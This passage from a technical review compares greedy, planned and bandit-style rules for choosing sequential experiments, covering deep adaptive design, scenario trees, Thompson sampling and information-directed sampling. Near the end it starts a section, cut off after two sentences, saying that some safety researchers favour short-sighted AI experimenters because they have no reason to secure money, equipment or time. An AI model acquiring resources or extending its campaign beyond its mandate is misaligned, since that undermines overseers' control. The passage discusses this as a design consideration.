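| 16 | 0.0251 | 0.0016 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| 64 | 0.0592 | 0.0009 | 1.16 | 0.018 |

One trial is nearly useless because only a result above 16 would make the new treatment look better than the old one, and the probability of that is about 1 in 50,000. After 16 trials, the probability that the new treatment looks better is 8%. Each trial adds more than the one before until the eighth or ninth, and after that each adds less.

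Suppose each trial costs 0.001. The first trial brings a benefit of only 0.000001, so a greedy experimenter never starts, even though sixteen trials would cost 0.016 and bring a benefit of 0.025. A greedy experimenter who valued trials by the information they give, in bits, would start, because the first trial gives the most information about the new treatment and each later one gives less. The drawback of this measure is that a treatment with no real chance of winning can still yield a lot of information.

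Frazier and Powell (2010) analyse this effect in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, for the problem of finding the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. When there are many identical alternatives, ignoring some of them is often better than dividing the measurements equally, since an equal division may leave every alternative with too few measurements to affect the choice. They also show that returns diminish once each alternative has enough measurements.

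The effect was known before their paper and is not limited to normal distributions. In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that under certain conditions the value of information has increasing returns over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001) revisit this result in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Roughly, a tiny amount of information has no value if it leaves the best decision unchanged, so returns have to rise at some point if more information is worth anything.

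The greedy rule for choosing between alternatives is called the *knowledge gradient*. It picks the measurement that would most improve the final choice if it were the last one. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, an annotated list of Powell's papers, describes the rule as certain to find the best alternative given unlimited measurements, but warns that it can learn poorly when returns increase at first. Frazier and Powell's remedy, KG(*), calculates the average benefit per measurement for different numbers of repeats and ranks the alternatives by their highest average. In the treatment example, the average peaks at 0.0016 per trial with 17 trials, which is more than the cost of 0.001 per trial. Starting therefore makes sense, but only if the experimenter can run something like 17 trials. Four trials would cost 0.004 and bring a benefit of 0.002, so if only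 four are possible, the greedy decision not to start is correct.

### Checking a problem for these risks

An experimenter can look for most of these problems before the campaign begins, using the same model that would choose the experiments.

1. Calculate the EIG of some pairs of experiments as well as single ones. If a pair is worth more than the sum of its parts, greedy choice may overlook it. The check can miss larger combinations. If two random bits hide $z$ instead of one, no pair of tests reveals anything, and only all three together do.
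2. Simulate the greedy first experiment and look at the posteriors it produces. Two or more separate clusters of possibilities, like the mirror-image locations of the source, are a warning sign. It is then worth trying a few less symmetric first experiments and comparing the total EIG after two steps.
3. List everything that an experiment moves, uses up or damages, and everything in the surroundings that will change on a known schedule. These matter only if later experiments cannot cheaply make up for them. A sensor that can reach any location in time and at no cost loses nothing by starting in the wrong place.
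4. If the payoff is a decision, calculate the benefit of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 repetitions of each experiment. A benefit per repetition that rises at first means that a greedy rule may stop too early or neglect the experiment altogether, provided that the budget is large enough to reach the part of the curve where repetition pays.

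## The case for planning the whole campaign

Advocates of planning, such as Foster and colleagues, judge a campaign by how much the experimenter knows at the end. Their case is stronger when experiments share a budget or a sensor has to travel. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such limits "fundamentally reshape the optimal experimental strategy", because each experiment then affects which others are possible. The 63% guarantee for greedy choice doesn't cover moving sensors.

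The main obstacle is computation, since the tree of possible histories is usually far too large to search. One way around this is to train a neural network on simulated campaigns before the real one begins. This produces an *amortised policy*, so called because the training computation is spread over every later use. The other way is to plan during the campaign, but only a few experiments ahead or in a simplified form.

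### Deep adaptive design

Deep adaptive design (DAD) skips the recursion and searches for a good policy directly. Its objective is the total EIG of a policy $\pi$, which Foster and colleagues write without any of the posteriors in between:

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\text{total}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(h_T\mid\theta,\pi)-\log p(h_T\mid\pi)\big]$$

$h_T$ is the complete history of a campaign of $T$ experiments. The first probability is easy to calculate because it is the product of the likelihoods of the $T$ results. The second is the average of that product over the prior, which has no closed form for most models.

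DAD estimates the second probability by sampling. Let $\theta_0$ be the value that generated a simulated history, and draw $L$ alternatives $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ from the prior. The training objective is then

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\pi,L)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(h_T\mid\theta_0,\pi)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}p(h_T\mid\theta_\ell,\pi)}\right]\le\mathrm{EIG}_{\text{total}}(\pi).$$

This is the *sequential contrastive bound*. It rewards a policy for producing results that fit the true value much better than they fit the alternatives. It is a lower bound because the average in the denominator includes $\theta_0$ and so overestimates the probability of the history under the prior. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/L$.

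The bound cannot exceed $\log(L+1)$, because the numerator is also one of the $L+1$ terms averaged in the denominator. The denominator is therefore at least the numerator divided by $L+1$, so the ratio is at most $L+1$. Intuitively, picking the true value out of $L+1$ candidates cannot yield more than $\log(L+1)$ of information.

Suppose a policy identifies one of eight equally likely hypotheses with three error-free tests, a gain of 3 bits. With one alternative, the bound gives 0.88 bits and has a ceiling of 1 bit. With seven alternatives it gives 2.25 bits, and with 63 about 2.9. Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) ran into the ceiling in *TestBED*, a software toolkit and comparison of these methods, when they trained DAD with 2,000 alternatives, for which the ceiling is 7.6 nats. The networks came close to it within an hour. After that, better policies scored barely higher on the objective,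 although the finished policies gained roughly twice as much information as the ceiling.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a "true" value $\theta_0$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a whole campaign. The network turns the empty history into a first design, the simulator draws a result using $\theta_0$, the network turns that design and result into a second design, and so on up to experiment $T$.
3. Draw the $L$ alternatives and calculate the logarithm in the bound.
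4. Work out how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter that number, and adjust the weights to raise it.

The method plans ahead because of its last step. The first design affects the first result, which affects the second design, and so on to the final score. If results are continuous, the programmer can write each one as a function of $\theta_0$, the design and some random noise. With the noise held fixed, the whole campaign becomes one differentiable formula, and the calculation in step 4 includes all of these effects. It therefore accounts for how the first design improves the last posterior, without requiring $V_{n-1}$.

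The network's structure uses a symmetry of the problem. If each result depends only on $\theta$ and its own design, then the order of past experiments makes no difference to the posterior or to the best next design. DAD therefore passes each design and result through the same small network $E$, adds up the outputs and feeds the sum to a second network $F$:

$$\pi(h_t)=F\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t}E(\xi_k,y_k)\Big)$$

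Reordering the history leaves the sum unchanged, so the network doesn't have to learn this symmetry from examples. The network can also accept a history of any length.

The best policy depends on how many experiments remain, which is why $V_n$ has the subscript $n$, but the sum doesn't explicitly encode that number. Kerrigan and colleagues found that DAD improved substantially when the network also received the number of the current experiment as input.

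After training, the network's weights stay fixed. During the real campaign, it uses the history to choose each design in milliseconds, so it can be faster than a greedy method. In one search for hidden sources, DAD chose 30 designs in 0.05 seconds, while a greedy method that recalculated the posterior each time took about two and a half hours. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the voltage of an electric motor to learn its unknown constants. Even a deliberately simple greedy rule eventually became too slow to finish between readings, while a trained policy needed 24 microseconds per choice. Training takes hours, but one network can serve thousands of participants in the same survey.

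A DAD policy can output only designs, so it cannot lengthen the campaign or request more money unless someone adds that option to the set of designs and its effects to the simulator. The simulated campaigns used in training also all run to experiment $T$, so the policy never trains on a campaign that is shut down early.

### Fewer requirements

The original DAD needs a formula for the likelihood, results that don't depend on earlier experiments, and designs that vary continuously. Later methods relax these conditions.

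*Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) removes the first two. Many scientific models can generate results without giving their probabilities. A simulator of an epidemic with random transmission, for example, can produce case counts but may have no usable formula for the probability of a given count. Implicit DAD trains a second network, the *critic*, alongside the policy. The critic gives a score $U(h_T,\theta)$ for how well a history and a parameter value match, and $\exp U$ replaces the likelihood in the contrastive bound. A perfect critic recovers DAD's objective, including the ceiling of $\log(L+1)$. The paper also offers another bound that has no ceiling but is noisier to estimate.

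Implicit DAD also works when a result depends on earlier experiments, as in a time series, where the network must account for the order of the experiments. After the campaign, the critic can help estimate the posterior. The simulator must still be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in the design would change the result.

That calculation is impossible when the designs are separate options, such as a choice between five drugs. In 2022, Tom Blau and colleagues used reinforcement learning for such problems. Their method gives a reward after each simulated experiment and trains a second network to estimate the total reward still to come if the experimenter runs a given design now. This estimate corresponds to $g+V_{n-1}$ in the Bellman recursion. Training then shifts the policy towards designs with high estimates, without differentiating the simulator.

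Reinforcement learning usually includes a *discount factor*, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, information gained ten experiments from now counts for 35% of its value, so discounting can shorten the planning horizon even when the campaign is long. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (Barlas and Salako, 2025) lists the discount factor among the settings that Blau and colleagues tuned for performance.

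*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* keeps DAD's training method for experiments in which every factor is either high or low. The simulator uses the two-level designs, but the gradient calculation treats them as if they varied smoothly. Training can then push the network's outputs to extremes too early, so that the policy chooses nearly the same design every time. The paper counters this by penalizing large outputs.

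### Learning to infer as well as to design

A DAD policy chooses experiments but doesn't report what they revealed, so the experimenter still has to calculate the posterior. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, train one network for both jobs. One part outputs an estimate $q(\theta\mid h)$ of the posterior, and the other picks the next design from a list of candidates. Whoever runs a simulation knows the true $\theta$, so the reward for experiment $t$ can be

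$$R_t=\log q(\theta\mid h_t)-\log q(\theta\mid h_{t-1}),$$

which is positive if the result made the network's own posterior more confident in the truth. Added up over a campaign, the terms in between cancel. The average total is a lower bound on the total EIG, provided that $q$ starts out equal to the prior, and the bound gets tighter as $q$ gets closer to the true posterior. The experimenter can also tell ALINE at run time which parameters matter, without retraining it.

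Although ALINE's stated objective covers the whole campaign, its training rule appears to produce a greedy policy. A standard rule of this type would reinforce each design in proportion to all the rewards that follow it, but ALINE's published formula reinforces design $\xi_t$ in proportion to the single reward $R_t$. Huang and colleagues describe this as maximising the cumulative reward. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that the trained policy is myopic, and the formula supports that conclusion.

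In the earlier example with tests A, B and C, reading the random bit with test A gives no information about $z$ by itself, so under ALINE's formula its average reward is zero and training favours the error-prone test C. Under the standard rule, A would also be credited with the full bit that B yields afterwards. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same formula, so the criticism should apply to its method too.

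*JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2025) also trains design and inference together, but it credits early designs for later improvements. One network summarises the history, another chooses the design and a third samples from the posterior. The third is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and can represent posteriors with several separate peaks. Training reduces the sum of the posterior errors measured after each experiment. An early result that improves all later posteriors therefore counts many times, so this objective favours early learning more than DAD's does. To keep training manageable, JADAI ignores how an early result changes the designs chosen later, an effect that DAD includes.

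In *Action-BED* (2026), the second network makes the decision that the experiments are meant to inform, such as choosing a best estimate of $\theta$. Training reduces the expected loss from that decision. This avoids estimating the probability of each history under the whole prior, so there is no $\log(L+1)$ ceiling.

As of November 2026, there is no single best method. Kerrigan and colleagues gave five types of trained policy the same computing time on eight tasks, and none performed best on all of them, though Action-BED was clearly the best at finding hidden sources. They didn't test JADAI or the methods that plan during the campaign.

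### Retraining during the campaign

A policy trained in advance has to handle every history that might occur, but a real campaign produces only one. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) therefore improves the policy during the campaign, using the history observed so far. By the chain rule, the total EIG splits at any experiment $\tau$ into the gain so far and the gain still possible. Later designs can't change the first part, so the best policy for the remaining experiments depends only on the history, not on how the earlier policy chose its designs.

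Step-DAD begins with an ordinary DAD policy. After experiment $\tau$, the experimenter calculates the posterior from the real results and uses it as the new prior. The experimenter then retrains the network on simulated campaigns that start from this prior and last for the remaining $T-\tau$ experiments. This can be done once or several times, depending on how long the campaign can be paused. Retraining changes the weights, but the network still outputs only designs and its objective is still information about $\theta$.

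### Scenario trees

Guo and colleagues' method, COPEx, handles limits that were unknown during training. For example, it may turn out that a sensor can move only a short distance between readings. Researchers who ask people to compare baskets of goods may want to limit how much the baskets change in total, to avoid confusing participants. COPEx adds a *constraint state* to the Bellman recursion to record things like the sensor's position or the remaining budget. This lets the planner account for how using the budget now rules out some later experiments.

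Before each real experiment, COPEx builds a *scenario tree*:

1. Start from the current history and constraint state, and propose a design.
2. Use the model to invent $m$ possible results. Each starts a branch with its own updated posterior.
3. Propose a next design on every branch, invent results for it, and continue to the chosen depth.
4. Add up the EIGs, averaging over the branches, and adjust all the designs in the tree together to raise the total without breaking any limits.

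The experimenter runs only the first design. After the real result is observed, COPEx builds a new tree, so the simulated results never enter the data. Two networks trained in advance make this fast enough to use. One estimates the posterior on each branch, and the other, an ALINE policy, supplies starting designs for the optimiser to improve.

The computation grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With two invented results per design, a horizon of 4 requires 15 designs and a horizon of 10 requires 1,023. (Guo and colleagues call greedy choice $H=0$, so their $H=3$ is a horizon of 4.) Guo and colleagues recommend one or two invented results per design, since more made little difference in their tests. With only one, the tree is a single imagined future and cannot represent different reactions to different results.

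A deeper tree is not always better, even when there is time to search it. In the survey task, a horizon of 4 gave less information than a horizon of 2. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because errors in the estimated posterior build up along the branches.

### Planning a batch and running one experiment

BINOCULARS avoids branching altogether. Jiang and colleagues calculate the best static design for all the remaining experiments, run one of them, and then use the result to calculate a new static design for the rest. With $n$ experiments left, this amounts to choosing

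$$\xi=\arg\max_{\xi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[g(h,\xi,y)\big]+\max_{X}\mathbb{E}\big[G(X\mid h')\big]\Big\},$$

where $X$ is a set of $n-1$ further designs and $G(X\mid h')$ is the expected payoff from running them all after history $h'$. The Bellman recursion has $V_{n-1}(h')$ in place of the second term. BINOCULARS fixes $X$ before it has the next result, so it underestimates what an adaptive experimenter could achieve.

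BINOCULARS does better than greedy choice in one of the earlier examples and slightly worse in another. With two tests to find $z$, the best static pair is A and B. BINOCULARS runs one and then the other, gaining the full bit, while greedy choice gets 0.742. For the hidden point on a line, the best static breaks are at one third and two thirds. BINOCULARS makes one of them and then halves whichever piece contains the point, for a total of 1.92 bits, compared with 1.58 for the static design and 2 for greedy choice.

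Jiang and colleagues' argument allows the experimenter to run any member of the batch first, and they often choose the one with the highest immediate payoff. This is safe only if the order doesn't matter. In the earlier example, this choice would run the destructive test first and use up the sample. When an experiment changes the state that later ones start from, the plan has to be an ordered sequence, and the experimenter has to begin with its first step.

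| Method | When it plans | What changes during the campaign | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAD, implicit DAD | Before | Nothing | Whole campaign |
| Reinforcement learning (Blau and colleagues) | Before | Nothing | Whole campaign, less if discounted |
| ALINE | Before | Nothing | One experiment, in effect |
| JADAI | Before | Nothing | Whole campaign, with every posterior counted |
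| Step-DAD | Before and during | The network's weights | All remaining experiments |
| COPEx | During | The plan, after each result | Usually 2 to 4 experiments |
| BINOCULARS | During | The plan, after each result | Up to all remaining experiments, without adapting |

### Known weaknesses

Every method here depends on its model, but a frozen policy depends on it doubly because, as Hedman and colleagues point out, the model both generates the simulated histories and determines how much information each is worth. If the real results are unlike anything in the simulations, the network still outputs a design, but nothing in its training ensures that the design is sensible. A greedy experimenter would at least recalculate from the real data at each step.

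Even a smaller change, such as a new prior, requires retraining an ALINE network. Zhao and colleagues address this by letting the experimenter supply a new prior or data from earlier campaigns as extra inputs, and filtering out whatever conflicts with the current results. New limits on the designs are harder to handle because, as Guo and colleagues explain, blocking forbidden designs pushes a trained policy into histories that were absent from its training.

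Training usually also assumes a particular campaign length. A first experiment that is best for a campaign of two may be a poor choice if the second never happens, as in the search that starts off-centre. However, Foster and colleagues found that a DAD network trained for 30 experiments still beat their other methods at different lengths. JADAI trains on campaigns of random length up to a maximum, which should make it less sensitive to an early end.

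Training may also fail to find the best policy. Hedman and colleagues expect this shortfall to grow in longer campaigns, because there are more possible histories and training can cover only a small share of them. Planning could also help most in long campaigns.

Finally, a trained policy may choose a design with a lower EIG than the alternatives, and its output doesn't show which later experiments are supposed to make up for it. An outsider could simulate many campaigns from each possible first design and compare the total information gain, though this would rely on the same model and policy. Choices made by COPEx and BINOCULARS are easier to check because each comes with a list of the later experiments it was meant to prepare for.

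## The case for better one-step rules: Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation and relies on long chains of simulated results. Some researchers instead plan only one step at a time and change how they choose it. The EC² payoff was an early example. The best-studied rules of this kind, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling, come from problems in which every experiment also earns a reward. Neither rule calculates what will happen in later rounds, but both provably learn well over thousands of rounds.

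### Bandits and regret

In a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a player repeatedly chooses one of several *arms*. Each arm gives a random reward, and the player sees only the reward of the arm just played. An arm could be a treatment, an advertisement or a chemical recipe. The player wants a high total reward, so they must balance trying unfamiliar arms against playing the one that looks best so far.

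*Regret* measures what the player loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If $\mu_a$ is the mean reward of arm $a$, $A^*$ is the best arm and $A_t$ is the arm played in round $t$, then

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_{A^*}-\mu_{A_t}\big).$$

A player who settles on an arm whose average reward is 0.3 below the best arm's has an expected regret of 300 after 1,000 rounds and 3,000 after 10,000. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

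### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed his rule in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one possible mean reward for each arm from the current posterior.
2. Play the arm with the highest draw.
3. Update the posterior with the reward.

Suppose there are two arms that each pay 1 or 0, and all success rates are equally likely at first. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the posterior for an arm's success rate is a Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$ distribution, which has mean $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. Three rounds might go like this:

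| Round | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Probability that arm 1 is better | Draws | Play | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,1) | 1/2 | 0.62, 0.35 | Arm 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Beta(1,2) | Beta(1,1) | 1/3 | 0.21, 0.74 | Arm 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Beta(1,2) | Beta(2,1) | 1/6 | 0.58, 0.49 | Arm 1 | 1 |

Arm 1's posterior is now Beta(2,2), and the probability that arm 1 is better has risen to 30%. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

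A greedy player would have chosen arm 2 in round 3, because its posterior mean was 2/3 compared with 1/3 for arm 1. Suppose the true success rates are 0.8 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. The greedy player returns to arm 1 only if the posterior mean of arm 2 falls below 1/3. There is an 85% chance that this never happens, in which case the player loses an average of 0.3 per round forever. Thompson sampling can still return to arm 1, because the posterior of a rarely played arm stays wide and can produce high draws. Even if arm 2's rate of 0.5 were known exactly, Thompson sampling would play arm 1 with probability 25% in each round until new results changed arm 1's posterior.

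### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, explain why regret stays low. Let $\Delta_t$ be the expected regret in round $t$, and let $g_t$ be the expected information gain about which arm is best, in nats. The *information ratio* is

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{\Delta_t^2}{g_t}.$$

A low ratio means the player incurs large regret only in informative rounds. In the first round of the example, the better of the two arms has an expected success rate of 2/3 and a randomly chosen arm has 1/2, so the expected regret is 1/6. The result gives 0.057 nats of information about which arm is better, and the ratio is 0.49.

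If the ratio never exceeds some number $\bar\Gamma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]\le\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,H(A^*)\,T},$$

where $H(A^*)$ is the entropy of the prior over which arm is best. The proof is short:

1. By definition, the expected regret in a round is $\sqrt{\Gamma_t g_t}$, which is at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma g_t}$.
2. For a fixed total of information, the sum of these square roots is largest when every round yields the same amount. The total regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,T\sum_t g_t}$.
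3. By the chain rule, the expected gains add up to the total expected drop in uncertainty about the best arm. This cannot exceed the initial uncertainty $H(A^*)$.

For Thompson sampling with rewards between 0 and 1, the information ratio is at most half the number of arms. Expected regret is high only if learning that the chosen arm is the best would greatly raise its expected reward, and in that case observing the arm's rewards also gives a lot of information about whether it is the best.

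With ten arms that are equally likely to be the best, the ratio is at most 5 and the entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{5\times2.3\times1000}$, or about 107. Choosing arms at random would give an expected regret of about 409 if all success rates were equally likely at first. Over ten rounds the bound is 10.7, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 10. Prior knowledge lowers the bound. If one arm has a 90% chance of being the best and the others share the rest equally, the bound for 1,000 rounds falls to 52.

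The bound also improves when arms share a structure. Suppose there are 1,000 recipes, and the mean reward of each is a weighted sum of five known features with unknown weights. The ratio is at most 2.5 instead of 500, and the bound for 1,000 rounds falls from a useless 1,858 to 131. The entropy term can still make the bound too pessimistic. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) points out that when actions are correlated, a "blurry" idea of the unknown is enough for low regret and takes far less information to acquire than the exact answer.

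### Information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling only plays arms that could be the best, so it can take more plays than necessary to find the best one. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which one ordinary arm has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. Suppose there are eight ordinary arms, plus an additional arm whose reward is $1/(2k)$ if arm $k$ is the good one. A single play of the additional arm reveals which arm is good, but Thompson sampling never plays it because its reward is at most 0.5, so it cannot be the best arm. Thompson sampling instead tries the eight ordinary arms one by one and fails 3.5 times on average before finding the good one. With 100 ordinary arms, it would fail 49.5 times on average.

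*Information-directed sampling* (IDS) chooses the probabilities $\pi$ of playing each arm so as to minimise the information ratio directly:

$$\pi_t=\arg\min_{\pi}\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)}.$$

Here $\Delta_t(\pi)$ and $g_t(\pi)$ are the expected regret and information gain when the player uses those probabilities. The ratio is never higher than under Thompson sampling, so the same bounds apply.

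In the example, each ordinary arm has an expected regret of 0.875 and yields 0.38 nats of information, for a ratio of 2.03. The revealing arm has an expected regret of 0.83 and yields 2.08 nats, for a ratio of 0.33, so IDS plays it once and then always plays the good arm. A greedy player would also start with the revealing arm, because its expected reward is higher than an ordinary arm's. But if the revealing arm gave no reward and still identified the good arm, the greedy player would avoid it, whereas IDS would still choose it, with a ratio of 0.48.

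Another of their examples resembles the search among hypotheses. One of 1,024 ingredients is active, and an equal mixture of $m$ ingredients gives a reward of $1/m$ if it contains the active one. The best choice is the pure active ingredient, so Thompson sampling only tests pure ingredients and may need about a thousand rounds. IDS tests mixtures of half the remaining candidates and finds the active ingredient in 10 rounds. Every mixture of remaining candidates has the same expected reward as a single candidate, so testing half of them doesn't lower the expected reward for that round.

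Sometimes the lowest ratio requires randomising between two arms. Suppose a standard treatment works half the time, and a new one works 75% of the time with probability 0.2 and otherwise 25% of the time. Using the standard treatment has an expected regret of 0.05 and provides no information, while using the new one has an expected regret of 0.2 and provides 0.085 nats of information. IDS chooses the new treatment with probability 1/3, compared with 0.2 for Thompson sampling.

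The knowledge gradient, the greedy rule for choosing between alternatives, never tries the new treatment. One success would raise the treatment's expected success rate only to 46%, so a single trial cannot change the decision. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, describe the rule as optimal when there are only two alternatives. Their result does not cover this example because they assume normally distributed noise, so an extreme result can always change the decision, and they count only the quality of the final choice. They also derive the 63% guarantee for the knowledge gradient if the payoff is adaptive submodular, but warn that the payoff may not have this property.

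Russo and Van Roy compared the rules on ten arms with unknown success rates over 1,000 rounds. KG(*), the version of the knowledge gradient that accounts for repeated measurements, did almost as well as IDS, but it requires the number of remaining rounds as an input.

| Rule | Average regret | Computing time per choice |
|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 0.011 seconds |
| KG(*), approximated | 18.4 | 0.075 seconds |
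| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 0.000025 seconds |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 0.000036 seconds |

The theoretical bound of 107 is almost four times Thompson sampling's actual regret. The knowledge gradient's regret varied widely, from below 0.7 in a tenth of the runs to above 159 in another tenth.

Knowing the number of rounds helps a little in short campaigns. With normally distributed rewards, the knowledge gradient, which uses that number, had a regret of 9.2 over 10 rounds, compared with 9.8 for a variant of IDS. Over 2,000 rounds, the knowledge gradient had the higher regret, at 80.0 compared with 68.4.

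IDS can combine weak pieces of evidence if each is informative by itself. But tests A and B from the earlier example reveal $z$ only together, so IDS, like greedy choice, assigns no value to running either one first, even if $z$ determines which treatment is better.

### Comparison with the best planned policy

A low regret bound does not show how much better a planner could do. For any number of rounds $T$, there are priors under which every policy has expected regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of arms. So planning cannot improve on square-root growth in the worst case, though it can still reduce regret by a constant factor.

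*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling plays a wrong arm at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy, including the best planned one. An early version of the AI model GPT-5.6 produced the proof, which settles a conjecture from 2014.

The factor of two is easy to check for a single round. If one of two arms has a 90% chance of being the best, playing it is wrong 10% of the time. Thompson sampling is wrong 18% of the time because it plays the other arm with 10% probability.

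Sellke and Valiant show a limit on how much a planner can gain by choosing more informative arms now to make fewer mistakes later. With $n+1$ rounds left, the best policy's expected number of mistakes is at least the sum of two numbers: half of Thompson sampling's chance of a mistake in the next round, and the expected number of mistakes the best policy would make in the remaining $n$ rounds if Thompson sampling had chosen the first observation. Repeating the argument round by round gives the factor of two.

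The result holds for every campaign length, even though Thompson sampling doesn't use the length, but it requires the arms to be independent. In the revealing-arm example they aren't, and Thompson sampling makes 3.5 mistakes on average when one would be enough. The theorem also counts playing a nearly optimal arm as a full mistake, so it doesn't guarantee that regret is within a factor of two of the minimum.

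In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) tested planning on a problem with one unknown arm and one known arm. They used the Bellman recursion to minimise the sum of squared expected regrets over all future rounds, and the resulting policy had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. Adding a single step of planning closed much of the gap. For this step, they calculated the squared regret to expect from each arm if Thompson sampling were used afterwards.

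Planning for the wrong objective can be worse than not planning. The *Gittins index* gives the optimal policy for independent arms when later rewards are discounted. As Qu and colleagues explain, this policy eventually settles on one arm, and with some probability it is the wrong one. Further exploration isn't worthwhile under discounting, but if the policy has settled on the wrong arm, its undiscounted regret grows linearly.

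*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) studied problems small enough to compute the exact optimum for discounted rewards. When two coins have mirror-image biases, flipping either one is equally informative, so IDS can play the coin that looks better, and its total regret stays bounded however long the game lasts. If one coin is known to be fair, only the other is informative, and regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Classical lower bounds imply the same growth rate for any policy that learns reliably. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) extends IDS to problems where actions are interventions in a system of causes and effects.

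### From bandits to experimental design

Most experimenters care about what they know at the end, not rewards along the way. For the case where only the final choice of arm matters, Russo and Van Roy prove a bound for greedily maximising information about which arm is best, and the bound doesn't depend on diminishing returns. With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, the final choice is on average at most 0.107 worse than the best arm.

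*Myopic Bayesian Design of Experiments via Posterior Sampling and Probabilistic Programming* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2018) applies Thompson's idea to experiments with almost any goal. The experimenter states the goal as a penalty between 0 and 1, such as the error of an estimate, that depends on the true value of the unknown quantity and the data collected. The method draws one possible value from the posterior and runs the experiment that would give the lowest expected penalty if that value were true. It then updates the posterior with the result and repeats with a new draw.

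They tested the method on four problems:

- estimating the three parameters of a curve;
- estimating 16 coefficients of a function on a square;
- using supernova data to estimate the Hubble constant and the fractions of dark matter and dark energy;
- learning a battery electrolyte's viscosity and solvation energy while also searching for the highest conductivity.

The method matched or beat specialised methods where they existed, and did slightly worse than a greedy rule that was told the true answer. None of the four tests included a planner.

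The comparison with planning is purely theoretical. It requires the penalty to be adaptive submodular and never to rise on average with more data, as well as one of three further conditions:

- The penalty depends only on the most recent experiments.
- A good next experiment always makes up part of the damage from a bad history.
- Extra data never make the greedy rule that knows the truth do worse later on.

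The reward here is 1 minus the penalty. For any fraction $\gamma$ below 1, $n$ posterior-sampling experiments achieve at least $1-\gamma$ times the reward that the best planned policy achieves with $\gamma n$ experiments, minus an error term. This holds even though the planned policy knows the truth in advance.

With ten designs and 1,000 possible truths, the error term under the third condition is 0.37 after 1,000 experiments and 0.12 after 10,000. If $\gamma$ is one half, the theorem guarantees that 10,000 experiments earn at least half the reward that the planned policy gets from 5,000, minus 0.12. Few laboratories can run that many experiments, so for a typical campaign the tests are better evidence than the theorem.

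Kandasamy and colleagues show why some further condition is necessary. Suppose one of two experiments causes a permanent penalty of 1, but nobody knows which. Any policy, including a planner, has a 50% chance of choosing the harmful one first. If a third experiment can identify the harmful one for a small one-time penalty, a planner would run it first. Posterior sampling never would, because it acts each time as if a randomly drawn answer were true, and if the answer were already known, the test would add a penalty with no benefit.

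### Learning without an objective about the future

Thompson sampling and IDS keep learning without any counterpart to the term $V_{n-1}$ in the Bellman recursion. The posterior carries forward everything relevant from earlier rounds, and the regret bound comes from summing over individual rounds. Uncertainty about the best arm is finite, and when the information ratio is bounded, every round with high expected regret is also expected to reduce that uncertainty. Neither rule therefore needs the number of remaining rounds as an input, and neither assigns any value to having more of them.

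IDS takes some account of the future, since information about the best arm is useful only in later rounds. But it does so through a fixed trade-off between current regret and current information. It doesn't calculate how useful the information will be later, so it would choose the revealing arm, despite its higher regret, even in the last round.

This way of learning works because the problem stays the same. Russo and Van Roy assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, whatever the player did before. Every arm therefore stays available, and a bad choice adds regret only in that round. This no longer holds when state carries over between rounds. The one-round information ratio leaves out any harm to later experiments, so IDS could use up the only sample on an informative test, just as greedy choice does.

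## The case for keeping AI experimenters short-sighted

Some AI safety researchers think it is an advantage that greedy choice leaves out the term $V_{n-1}$. A system that values only the next result has no reason to secure money, equipment or time for later experiments.

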